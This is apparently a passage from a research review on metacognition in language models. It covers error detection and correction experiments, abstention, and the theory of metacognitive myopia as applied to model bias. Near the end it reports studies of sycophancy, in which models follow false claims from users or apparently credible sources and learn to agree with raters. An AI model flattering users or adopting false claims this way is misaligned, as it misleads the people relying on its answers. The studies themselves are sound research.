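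Two features of the comparison may help explain why the classifier failed to predict spoiled answers. Goel and colleagues trained it to detect whether an error was present, and every problem in the comparison contained one. A classifier trained to predict failure might have done better. The planted errors also caused only a small share of the wrong answers, since the models solved 23–31% of the problems without them and 4 to 8 points fewer with them. When Goel and colleagues had the models regenerate the corrupted step, the classifier flagged errors far less often, but accuracy did not improve.

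These experiments are good evidence that a network can contain information about an error without that information affecting its output. A monitoring–control gap requires a model to form a judgment about its own answer and then not act on it, which the experiments don't show.

### From a stated problem to a different action

Researchers can test control more directly once the model has put the problem into words. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. They wrote six conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment, and added misleading documents to those the model retrieved. They asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence and, in the next question, to make a recommendation.

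Human raters found that models gave dangerous recommendations about as often when they acknowledged the conflicting evidence as when they did not. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the rate after an acknowledgement ranged from 2.2 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence but still recommended the dangerous option.

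The human ratings matter because most of the paper's figures come from small models acting as judges, which greatly overestimated danger. For Qwen2.5-7B, the automated judge classified 67% of the final recommendations as dangerous, while people classified 15% as dangerous in the sample they rated. The automated measure of acknowledgement was also crude, since the word "however" triggered 41% to 68% of its flags.

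Noticing that two documents disagree is a judgment about the documents, which a model can make without monitoring its own processing. The result therefore concerns how weakly a written warning affects a later recommendation. This weakness isn't universal. When Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it was allowed to express uncertainty, human-rated danger fell from 15% to 8%. However, none of their prompts helped Llama-3-8B, according to the automated judge's ratings.

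*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether showing models their own scores would reduce their errors. Each of the 16 models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, worked on tasks that included subjects in which it had earlier scored badly. In those subjects, the models went ahead alone and got the answer wrong 60% of the time. Showing them their scores made no significant difference, but this failure rate fell to 14.3% when outside software used the scores to decide what a model could do alone.

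That drop is partly a result of how failure is measured. A question doesn't count as a failure if the model hands it to someone else, so a rule that handed over every question would have a failure rate of zero. The scores alone had no clear effect, which is more informative because Wang had supplied the monitoring and the models still didn't change what they did. But a low score in a subject is only a general warning, and a model might respond better to doubt about a particular step.

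### When the doubt comes from outside

Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B) solved mathematics problems step by step and rated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then used the correct solutions to locate the first wrong step in each flawed attempt.

At the first wrong step in a solution, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings separated wrong steps from right ones little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56).

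Theron then cut solutions off after the wrong step, replaced the model's rating with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. To measure the harm from false alarms, Theron did the same to solutions that were correct so far. The table gives the results when Theron also instructed the model to re-examine its work if its rating fell below 50%.

| Model | Errors corrected after 95% rating | Errors corrected after 10% rating | Correct work still solved after 95% rating | Correct work still solved after 10% rating | Break-even share of justified warnings |
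|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% | 20.5% |

All four models corrected more errors after the low rating with the extra instruction. The low rating alone also helped, though the gains were mostly smaller. For every model except Mistral, the two together worked nearly as well as telling the model that the step contained an error.

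Doubt also damaged correct work. If a low rating gains G percentage points on flawed solutions and costs C points on sound ones, it helps overall only when the share of warnings that are justified exceeds

C / (G + C)

For Llama, that is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. Phi-4's low threshold is uncertain because its results come from only 25 problems.

Whether the doubt was justified made little difference to how the models responded. After a low rating and the instruction to re-examine, Llama went back over its work in about 92% of cases, whether the step was right or wrong. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of cases either way, and Qwen in 47% of flawed solutions and 42% of sound ones. These models can act on a warning, but they rarely produce one and can't distinguish justified warnings from unjustified ones. If a bias leads a model to make the same error with high confidence every time, its own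 ratings won't trigger a re-examination.

### Three possible causes

Theron considers three explanations for the missing warnings but does not choose between them. One is commitment to earlier text. Once a model has written a step, the most likely continuation treats that step as correct. A low rating inserted from outside might interrupt this. If commitment is the cause, the same model should find the error more easily when given the work in a fresh prompt. Theron did not test this.

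Another explanation is that the models can't evaluate the step at all. The indiscriminate backtracking fits this well, since a model that could evaluate its work would have dismissed more false alarms. Theron cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues that also fits this explanation well. It found that models could not locate reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were.

Theron argues against this explanation because Phi-4 is much better at mathematics than the other models, yet its ratings were no more informative. But Theron chose problems that each model solved only some of the time, so Phi-4's errors came from problems that were hard for Phi-4. A stronger model may be no better than a weaker one at detecting errors on problems at the limit of its own ability.

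The remaining possibility is that the network registers the error but the written percentage doesn't reflect it. Goel and colleagues' results fit this, because the activations revealed planted errors that the model never mentioned in its text. A planted error may be easier to detect than a model's own, though, because it conflicts with what the model would have computed. The faulty processing behind a model's own mistake may also make the answer look right. Theron could have checked the token probabilities at the wrong step for hidden doubt but left that for later work.

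Yu and colleagues place their models' failure even later, when the model selects a recommendation. Qwen2.5-7B's attention to words marking a contradiction was two to four times as high when it gave a dangerous recommendation as when it gave a safe one, so the model is unlikely to have simply lost track of the conflict. But the evidence is correlational, and a classifier using the model's activations predicted dangerous recommendations with only 64.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

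The explanation may differ from task to task, and so does the remedy. If the model is committed to its earlier answer, a fresh review would help. If it detects the error internally but doesn't report it, reading its activations would help. If it can't evaluate the step, neither would help, and correcting the error would take a better model or outside evidence.

### Abstaining

Declining to answer is the least demanding form of control because it requires only detecting that an answer is doubtful, not locating the error or correcting it. Several larger models decline selectively. In Cacioli's battery, eight of the 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, withdrew wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than the rate for right answers. Moving the battery's cut-offs by five points reclassifies about half of the models, but a difference as large as Sonnet's 39.4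 points would still be well above the cut-off.

A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size. Qwen 80B Instruct withdrew wrong answers 29.5 points more often than right ones, but for Qwen 80B Think, the reasoning version of the same size, the difference was only 1.5 points. On the factual claims, DeepSeek V3.2 kept 97.8% of its answers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its own. In both pairs, the reasoning model treated nearly all its answers the same way, whether they were right or wrong, but reasoning training doesn't consistently make models more cautious or more confident.

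### Correcting without outside feedback

Correcting an error is harder than detecting it, because the model must also produce something better. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to reconsider often made their answers worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works mainly with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. In 2026, Theron described both papers and reached a similar conclusion about small models.

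The break-even formula helps to explain why reviewing everything can backfire. A request to reconsider every solution acts as a warning about each one, so the share of justified warnings equals the share of solutions that are wrong. A careless review therefore puts more correct answers at risk when the model is more accurate. If Llama responded to such a request as it did to Theron's low ratings, reviewing everything would improve its accuracy only if more than 59% of its solutions were wrong.

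The claim that language models cannot self-correct is too strong for newer reasoning models. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that explore alternatives and backtrack within a chain of thought, without outside feedback while they work. Theron did not test any of these models and warns against extending the results to them. Liu and colleagues cite work in which improving a model's ability to verify its own answers also improved its reasoning. They also review findings that reflection often barely changes a model's confidence, and that reasoning models struggle to use metacognitive information. A model can learn to write "wait" and try another method because doing so tended to earn rewards in training, whether or not it has detected an error in the current attempt. The resulting correction is still useful, but it isn't by itself evidence that the model is monitoring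 its own reasoning.

### Deciding where to spend effort

A model also exercises control when it decides how much work to put into a problem. Cao and colleagues found that models didn't reliably reason for longer on problems they rated as doubtful. The strongest contrary evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments in AI research.

In each of eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or predicting human preferences, the model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and took the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. They measured efficiency as

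efficiency = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

with both times taken at the same level of performance. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

This impressive control of effort contradicts any general claim that language models can't regulate their own work. However, TasteVal doesn't measure self-monitoring. The model received a score after each experiment, so it could abandon a bad idea without recognizing on its own that the idea was bad. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts who still had their scores fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. In almost every run, the model sensibly built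 its own test to replace the missing feedback.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed or abandoned an idea partway through.

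Models may be able to do more of this checking than they normally do. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to do a set amount of thinking before going idle between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

### From small models to the strongest ones

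Most of the experiments that trace an error through a network used open models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, because researchers can read and alter their activations. These experiments show that a network can carry information about an error that its output doesn't reflect. Neither their percentages nor their conclusions about where the process fails should be applied to flagship models.

Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. When Qwen2.5 models acknowledged a conflict, human raters judged 33% of their recommendations dangerous at 1.5 billion parameters, 54% at 7 billion, 77% at 14 billion and 91% at 32 billion. These figures come from few cases and one family of models. In the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave almost no dangerous recommendations under ordinary instructions, even according to the automated judge, which overcounted them. Galeone and colleagues found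 that Gemma 2-9B resembled the 2-billion-parameter version internally but resisted the steering that had worked on the smaller model, so even a modest change in size can alter how a model responds.

Some control failures clearly occur in large models. In Wang's test, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate of the 16 models, but it still answered on its own and got the answer wrong on 39% of the questions in its weak subjects. In Cacioli's battery, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to keep its wrong answers. Newer models have since overtaken those in both tests, and progress is fast. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Theron's experiment would be worth repeating on the largest open models, since it only requires editing a model's text partway through an answer.

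## The theory that weak metacognition sustains bias

If a model is as confident in its biased answers as in its correct ones, its confidence gives it no reason to revise them. The theory of metacognitive myopia explains bias by this lack of correction. Klaus Fiedler, a social psychologist at Heidelberg University, developed the theory to explain errors in human judgment. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter applied it to language models in 2024 and have since revised their account. They predict five kinds of bias, which they call symptoms.

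### Skewed samples in human judgment

People can't directly observe most of what they have to judge, such as the risk of a treatment or the talent of a job applicant. They infer it from a sample of experiences, reports and memories. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), Fiedler argues that these samples tend to be skewed, because people mostly take in what is nearby, striking or already the focus of their attention. People also lack the metacognitive ability to understand how a sample came about and correct for it, so the skew carries over into their judgments.

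On this account, a judgment can be biased even if memory and reasoning work perfectly. *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, which Fiedler edited with Juslin and Denrell, also makes this point. Suppose that 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so a positive result means a 7.5% chance of cancer. A researcher who instead collects the records of 500 women with cancer and 500 without it will find 400 positive results in the first group and 50 in the second. In this sample, 89% of the women with a positive result have cancer. Someone who tells a patient from the screening that her risk is 89% has counted correctly, but the figure is too high because the researcher chose a sample in which half the women had cancer.

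Metacognitive myopia means using the information at hand accurately while neglecting where it came from and how valid it is. Fiedler (2012) discussed the idea at length in *Meta-cognitive myopia and the dilemmas of inductive-statistical inference*. *Metacognitive Myopia* (Fiedler, Prager and McCaughey, 2023) divides it into failures of monitoring and failures of control.

The experiments usually give people a misleading sample and enough information to recognize that it is misleading. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019) asked people to estimate health risks and then gave them advice from experts, whose explanations revealed whether the advice was based on a sound or a skewed sample. Many participants used both kinds of advice, and some did so even when the bad advice came with an unmistakable warning. In *Metacognitive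 myopia in change detection*, people had to judge whether a proportion had changed between two samples. They readily noticed an increase only if the second sample was also larger, and feedback and a full explanation did not eliminate the error.

Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, studied repetition by having participants listen to recorded remarks about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. However, the speakers repeated some points in slightly different words, so participants heard six good remarks and four bad ones about D, and seven good and three bad about B. The third experiment doubled all these numbers. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

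| Experiment and condition | Rating of B | Rating of D | D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: no repetition | 46.2 | 59.8 | +13.6 |
| First: repetition, no warning | 56.4 | 55.4 | −1.0 |
| First: repetition, told to ignore it | 60.4 | 55.4 | −5.0 |
| Third: no repetition | 46.2 | 67.6 | +21.4 |
| Third: repetition, no warning | 60.0 | 57.3 | −2.7 |
| Third: repetition, told of speakers' motives | 52.8 | 66.0 | +13.2 |

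Repetition eliminated D's lead, even when participants were told to ignore it. Participants might have taken repetition by several speakers as a sign of agreement, so in the second experiment the same person repeated each point. This time D came out ahead of B, but his lead was only about two-fifths of what it was without repetition.

The warning in the third experiment, that certain speakers had selfish reasons to promote B or criticize D, worked much better and removed about two-thirds of the shift that repetition had caused. Fiedler, Ermark and Salmen (2021), in *Metakognitive Kurzsichtigkeit*, a German overview of the theory, later described this warning as of little use, which understates its effect. But *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that participants who received the warning still remembered the repeated points better, recalling 11% of them and only 5% of the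 others.

In these cases people mostly failed at control. They had heard about the repetition but couldn't stop learning from it, though they corrected their ratings once they knew which way to adjust them. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* separates monitoring from control more directly. People in this experiment knew which of their sources were no better than chance. They accurately reported being influenced more when more of these useless sources favoured their choice, but remained biased. The bias reduced their accuracy only slightly, so they may have had little reason to resist it.

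Fiedler, Ermark and Salmen suggest that weak metacognition may have been adaptive. Someone who questioned every piece of information would lose the benefits of trusting others and deciding quickly, and often nobody knows how to correct mathematically for a skewed sample.

### The argument applied to language models

Scholten and colleagues carry this account over to language models. Their argument has five steps:

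1. A model's training text and its prompts are skewed samples of the world.
2. A good statistical learner reproduces the patterns in its sample, including the skew.
3. Correcting the skew takes monitoring, in the form of a check on whether the sample is valid, and control, in the form of some way to act on the result.
4. Language models lack both.
5. The bias therefore persists in what they write.

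The second step follows from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Suppose that a share pᵢ of the texts with a given opening continue with token i, and that the model gives this token the probability qᵢ. The average prediction error, which training reduces, is

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

and it is lowest when qᵢ = pᵢ for every token. If 90% of the sentences that open with "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and the rest with "he", the best prediction is 90% "she". Nothing in the formula depends on how many nurses are women, or on who wrote the sentences and why.

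The way a model picks its words can then enlarge the skew. If it always chooses the most likely token, it will write "she" every time, even if the split in the text were only 60 to 40.

Scholten and colleagues have changed their causal claim since 2024. In their original abstract, they attributed the five symptoms to a lack of monitoring and control. In the current abstract, they attribute them to biased samples and add that monitoring and control "could account for" them. But in their summary they still trace the symptoms to missing metacognition, and in the conclusion they hold that biased sampling and metacognitive myopia jointly produce many of the biases.

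The joint version is the most defensible of the three. Its logic fits in a simple formula. If a sample is skewed by s points, a monitor flags the skew with probability m, and control removes a share r of it when it is flagged, then on average

remaining bias = s × (1 − m × r)

If a sample has a skew of 20 points, the monitor detects it half the time, and each correction removes 60% of it, 14 points remain on average. All 20 remain if the monitor never detects the skew or the correction removes none of it. If the sample has no skew, the quality of the monitor doesn't matter because there is nothing to correct. Weak metacognition therefore cannot create this kind of bias, but it can affect how much of it remains.

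### The five symptoms

The first symptom is neglect of source validity, which means giving invalid information the same weight as valid information. Fiedler, Ermark and Salmen illustrate this in humans with a 1967 study in which Jones and Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess the writers' real views. Readers assumed that the writers meant what they wrote, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. A language model would show the same neglect if it repeated a claim from a retracted study as readily as one from a sound study.

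The second symptom is susceptibility to repetition, in which a claim gains weight each time it recurs, although the later copies add no evidence. People in the flatmate experiments learned a little more from every repeated remark. Similarly, each copy of a sentence in the training text adjusts the network again. Developers remove many duplicate documents from this text, but paraphrases, which the flatmate experiments used, are harder to catch.

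Base-rate neglect is the failure to account for how common something is overall, as in the mammogram example. For language models, Scholten and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover any sample that depends on a hidden condition. One of their examples is programming forums. If 1,000 people read an obscure question and 997 move on because they don't know the answer, the training text contains the three replies and no record of the other readers. A model trained on such pages learns how people answer questions but not how often they can't, which would help to explain why it outputs an invented software function instead of "I don't know".

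A prompt can also impose a condition. Suppose the training text contains 200 opinions about a governing party and 100 about the opposition, and half of the opinions about each party are favourable. If a voter asks for the advantages of both parties, the model draws on 100 favourable opinions about the government and 50 about the opposition, so the government looks better. If the voter asks for the disadvantages, the model draws on the same numbers of unfavourable opinions, so the government looks worse. The text is equally favourable to both parties, so the apparent preference comes entirely from the wording of the question and the amount of coverage.

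The fourth symptom is a preference for popular options, which a model favours because so much has been written about them. Scholten and colleagues imagine someone asking a model for the greatest painters of the Renaissance. The model might favour Leonardo da Vinci over Raphael and Michelangelo because people have also written so much about his science. Popularity differs from repetition because it can come from many different points rather than copies of the same one.

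But popularity isn't always misleading. Another of their examples is that a model would favour the Big Bang over the rival Big Bounce theory because more texts discuss it. Cosmologists write more about the Big Bang partly because the evidence for it is strong, so a model that favoured the more popular theory here would be following the evidence indirectly. Discounting every popular view would do harm, so a monitor would have to find out why a view is popular before discounting it.

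The last symptom is confusion of levels of aggregation, which means applying a pattern from one level, such as a whole population, to another, such as a group or an individual. The extreme case is Simpson's paradox, where a trend within every group reverses in the pooled data. Scholten and colleagues illustrate it with invented data on industrial regions. Two European regions emit 10 and 20 units of carbon and cut their emissions by 30% and 40%, while two US regions emit 40 and 50 units and cut them by 5% and 15%. Within each continent, the region that emits more makes the larger cut. If a model pools all four as "Western" regions, larger emitters will appear to make smaller cuts.

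Scholten and colleagues call popularity and aggregation exploratory, so a failed prediction about either would weaken the theory less than a failed prediction about the first three symptoms. They also accept that several symptoms can occur together. The example of the two parties would fit popularity almost as well as base-rate neglect. This overlap makes any single symptom hard to confirm, because an experiment has to vary one feature of the sample while holding the others fixed.

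### How repetition reverses a preference

Scholten and colleagues adapt Fiedler's hidden-profile task to a model that learns about two options from three bodies of text. Some arguments appear in more than one of them.

| Option and method of counting | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, each argument once | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| A, with repeats | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| B, each argument once | 6 | 4 | +2 |
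| B, with repeats | 10 | 12 | −2 |

B is the better option if every argument counts once, but A wins if every appearance counts, so repetition can reverse the preference without anyone writing anything false. For example, the four arguments for A and the four against B might each appear in all three corpora, which gives each group 4 × 3 = 12 appearances. Of the six arguments against A, two might appear in all three corpora and the other four in only one, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 appearances. The six arguments for B follow the same pattern.

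Counting each argument once isn't always right either. Let k be the weight that an argument deserves when it appears in all three corpora. The balance for A is then

4k − (2k + 4) = 2k − 4

and the balance for B is 4 − 2k. A comes out ahead whenever k is greater than 2. If the corpora copied from one another, the extra appearances add nothing, k is 1 and B is better. If three groups of experts reached the same conclusions independently, their agreement is real evidence, k may be close to 3 and A is better.

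A monitor must therefore detect whether sources are independent, as well as whether they repeat each other. A model can sometimes judge independence for documents in its prompt, because they may include names, dates and quotations. This is much harder for training text, because the network's weights don't normally record which document each piece of information came from.

The example is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that a model's preference follows the number of favourable and unfavourable mentions, and whether this is true depends on the model and the question.

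### Problems with the argument

The theory explains why a bias goes uncorrected better than it explains where the bias comes from. Fiedler has always treated these as separate questions. Fiedler, Ermark and Salmen compare a first wrong judgment to a typing error in a letter, which hardly matters if the writer catches it before posting. They argue that a theory of irrational behaviour must also explain why the writer doesn't catch it. This is a useful correction to research that looks only at the source of an error. But the skew in the sample has to explain why a model favours one group over another. Missing metacognition doesn't explain that, just as missing proofreading doesn't explain why a letter contains one typing error rather than another.

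Simulations support the idea that metacognition can determine how much harm a bias does. In *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated agents that favoured evidence for their existing beliefs were less accurate than unbiased agents. Agents that relaxed this bias when their confidence was low did much better, and those with very good metacognition sometimes beat the unbiased agents. The benefit depended on confidence being low when errors were likely. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer's small models did not meet this condition on unfamiliar topics, where their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

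The fourth step of the argument, that models lack monitoring and control, is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cacioli's battery and GPT-5.5 on medical questions could both partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The first stage of training also encourages a model, to some extent, to represent the kind of source a text comes from. Text in a gossip column continues differently from text in a medical journal, so a model that recognises which one it is processing will predict the next word better.

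A narrower premise is more plausible, namely that models rarely check whether the sample behind an answer was valid. A model that recognises gossip columns well enough to imitate them may still not discount what it learned from them when someone asks a factual question. Evidence that models can generally spot their wrong answers doesn't count against this premise, because they may already have been unsure of those answers. Evidence against it would be lower confidence in answers that come from a skewed sample, even when the model gives those answers every time.

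The comparison with people is also inexact, because "metacognitive myopia" covers two different problems. In the flatmate experiments, people could notice the repetition but couldn't keep it from affecting them, so they needed better control. The small models in Theron's experiment had nearly the opposite problem. They could act on a warning but rarely produced one, so they needed better monitoring.

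It is debatable whether checking a sample counts as metacognition. Nelson and Narens use the term for processes concerned with one's own processing. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi deliberately extend it to include checks on the validity of outside information. The extension makes sense when a model draws on its training, because the sample is now part of the model and the question is why an answer seems right. But when someone pastes three copies of a press release into a prompt, noticing the copies is ordinary reading comprehension, and failing to notice them may not be evidence about self-monitoring.

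Scholten and colleagues concede that a model's judgment of its own reliability may itself be myopic, so even a working monitor might share the bias. In the hidden-profile example, a second model trained on the same three corpora would also arrive at 12 to 10 in favour of A and approve the first model's choice. Scholten and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on unfamiliar tasks, because the model that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict what it knew had trouble with new kinds of question.

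Some monitors may still work even if they share a source of text with the first model. That text also contains statistics textbooks that warn against counting duplicates, and a monitor with a different task from the first model might apply that warning. A program that traces each claim to its original source would not rely on the model's impressions.

The most serious difficulty is circularity. If the only evidence that a model lacks metacognition is that its bias persists, then the missing metacognition can't explain the bias. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert describe their account of people as functionalist rather than mechanistic, meaning that it identifies a function people fail to perform but not the process that fails. That is reasonable as a description. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to measure monitoring separately from bias and show that models that monitor their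 samples better are less biased after learning from the same skewed text. They would also have to improve monitoring alone and show that bias falls.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that models copy the biases in their training text. This can happen without any failure of metacognition. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text and has no second-order process that could fail. Unlike metacognitive myopia, copying explains the content of many biases. The two accounts are compatible, since the myopia theory also starts from skewed text. But if models only copied, their biases should match those in the text they learned from.

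In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found biases in language models that could not have come from existing stereotypes. They used a task from psychology in which a decision-maker repeatedly assigns members of invented groups to jobs and learns how each assignment turns out. Although the groups did not differ in ability, the models sorted them into different jobs, and did so more strongly than human participants did.

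The explanation lies in how the decision-maker collects its own sample. Suppose that members of groups X and Y both succeed 80% of the time. A model tries one member of each and from then on always picks the group with the better average. There is a 16% chance that X's first member fails and Y's succeeds:

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

X's average is then zero and Y's can never fall back to zero, so the model never chooses X again. The reverse is equally likely, so in 32% of runs the model stops choosing one of two equal groups after a single failure. Every later success reinforces that choice, and the model never collects the evidence that would correct it because it no longer tries the other group.

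This strongly supports Fiedler's sampling approach, because the model's sample is skewed even though its training text contains no opinion about the groups. It is weaker evidence about metacognition. A model with good monitoring would notice that it had tried X only once, but the experiment did not test whether better monitoring would prevent the bias. Of the interventions that Wu and colleagues tried, an explicit incentive to explore, which changes the sample itself, reduced the sorting most reliably.

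Post-training could also explain some biases. Human raters have their own prejudices and may prefer to hear that they are right. A model can learn from their ratings alone to agree with its users, even if its training text had no such tendency and its monitoring worked well. Defenders of metacognitive myopia could reply that the ratings are another skewed sample, but if every influence on a model counts as a sample, the theory rules out very little. A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training. If a bias appears only afterwards, the rewards probably introduced it, and a lack of monitoring could at most explain why the model didn't correct for it.

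Models might also be biased because they reason badly. A model that can't do the arithmetic of the mammogram problem will get the risk wrong however well it monitors itself. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Many follow Herbert Simon in attributing errors of judgment to limited mental capacity, whereas Fiedler, Ermark and Salmen maintain that people have the capacity to check misleading information but don't use it. They cite a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach, Fiedler and Freytag showed people news about invented shares, with some reports appearing on two programmes. The repeated reports swayed people despite a warning, but had less influence when a second task occupied people's working memory, even though a shortage of capacity should have made the bias worse.

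In Wu and colleagues' task, newer and larger language models sorted the groups more strongly. If limited reasoning were the general cause of bias, bias would shrink as models improve. The result therefore counts against that explanation, though limited reasoning could still account for errors on problems that involve difficult statistics.

A more direct test would check whether a model that can solve a problem as an exercise still makes the error when the same problem arises in ordinary use. GPT-4 did something similar when it complied with requests that contradicted what it knew about drug names. Lack of ability can't explain that, but metacognitive myopia and training that rewards compliance both can. Separating these two explanations would require changing either the rewards or the monitoring while leaving the other alone.

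## Tests of the five predicted biases

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, regard three of their five symptoms as well documented: neglect of source validity, susceptibility to repetition and base-rate neglect. Much of the evidence they cite shows that models are biased but not why. In research they cite, for example, language models linked prestigious jobs such as doctor to "he" three to six times as often as to "she", a wider gap than in real employment figures. Scholten and colleagues attribute this gap to repetition in the training text, but measuring the gap doesn't show that repetition caused it.

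Most recent experiments vary a single feature of the prompt, such as the source of a claim or the number of copies of it, because researchers can control a prompt far more easily than training text. Even a clear effect may not be a metacognitive failure. It is one only if the model had information that the sample was unreliable and gave that information too little weight. There is a simpler explanation if the model couldn't do the arithmetic, or if its answer was reasonable given the information it had.

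### Which source a model believes

If models neglected sources completely, changing the source of a claim would not change their answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used descriptions of 373 people, buildings, companies and other things, all invented, so the models could not rely on facts from their training. Changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions.

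Each prompt showed the two descriptions as tables and asked which of two answers, A or B, was right. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of A when the prompt named no sources, then attributed each table to a source and measured the change:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources, and 75% when table A comes from a government registry and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is the difference, 20 percentage points, which excludes any preference it already had for answer A. Because models often favour the first or last option, Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results over all pairs.

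All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model was also consistent, so one that preferred a government body to a newspaper and a newspaper to an individual also preferred the government body to the individual. The sources and facts were fictional, so these preferences reflect the type of source rather than the reputation of a particular newspaper.

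These results rule out complete source neglect, at least for sources named in the prompt. Most of the models slightly favoured women as sources, whereas research has found that people tend to trust men more, so the models did not simply copy human prejudices.

A model can rank sources without checking whether it has enough evidence. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even when they had no sources to settle the conflict. OLMo-2 32B gave this option an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-32B, the most cautious model, gave it 59.4%. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and comparison type, the model's stated preference was the reverse of the one it had shown when choosing between facts.

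Newer models also take sources into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy, the models followed the claim more often the higher that accuracy was.

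Following a credible source to a wrong answer can be good reasoning. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and another option a 5% chance. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, then picks that other option. The source's answer gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and the model's own answer gets 0.90 × 0.10/3 = 0.030, so the model should switch.

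This calculation assumes that the stated accuracy is true, which the models could not check. They seem to have accepted such information fairly readily. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves. This result fits a narrower version of the theory, in which models use information about a source without questioning where that information came from.

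A model that resists false claims may simply resist all claims. Shapira and colleagues tested this with suggested answers that were correct on half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5's low rate with users may not reflect better discernment. Instructions meant to stop models from deferring to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from credible sources.

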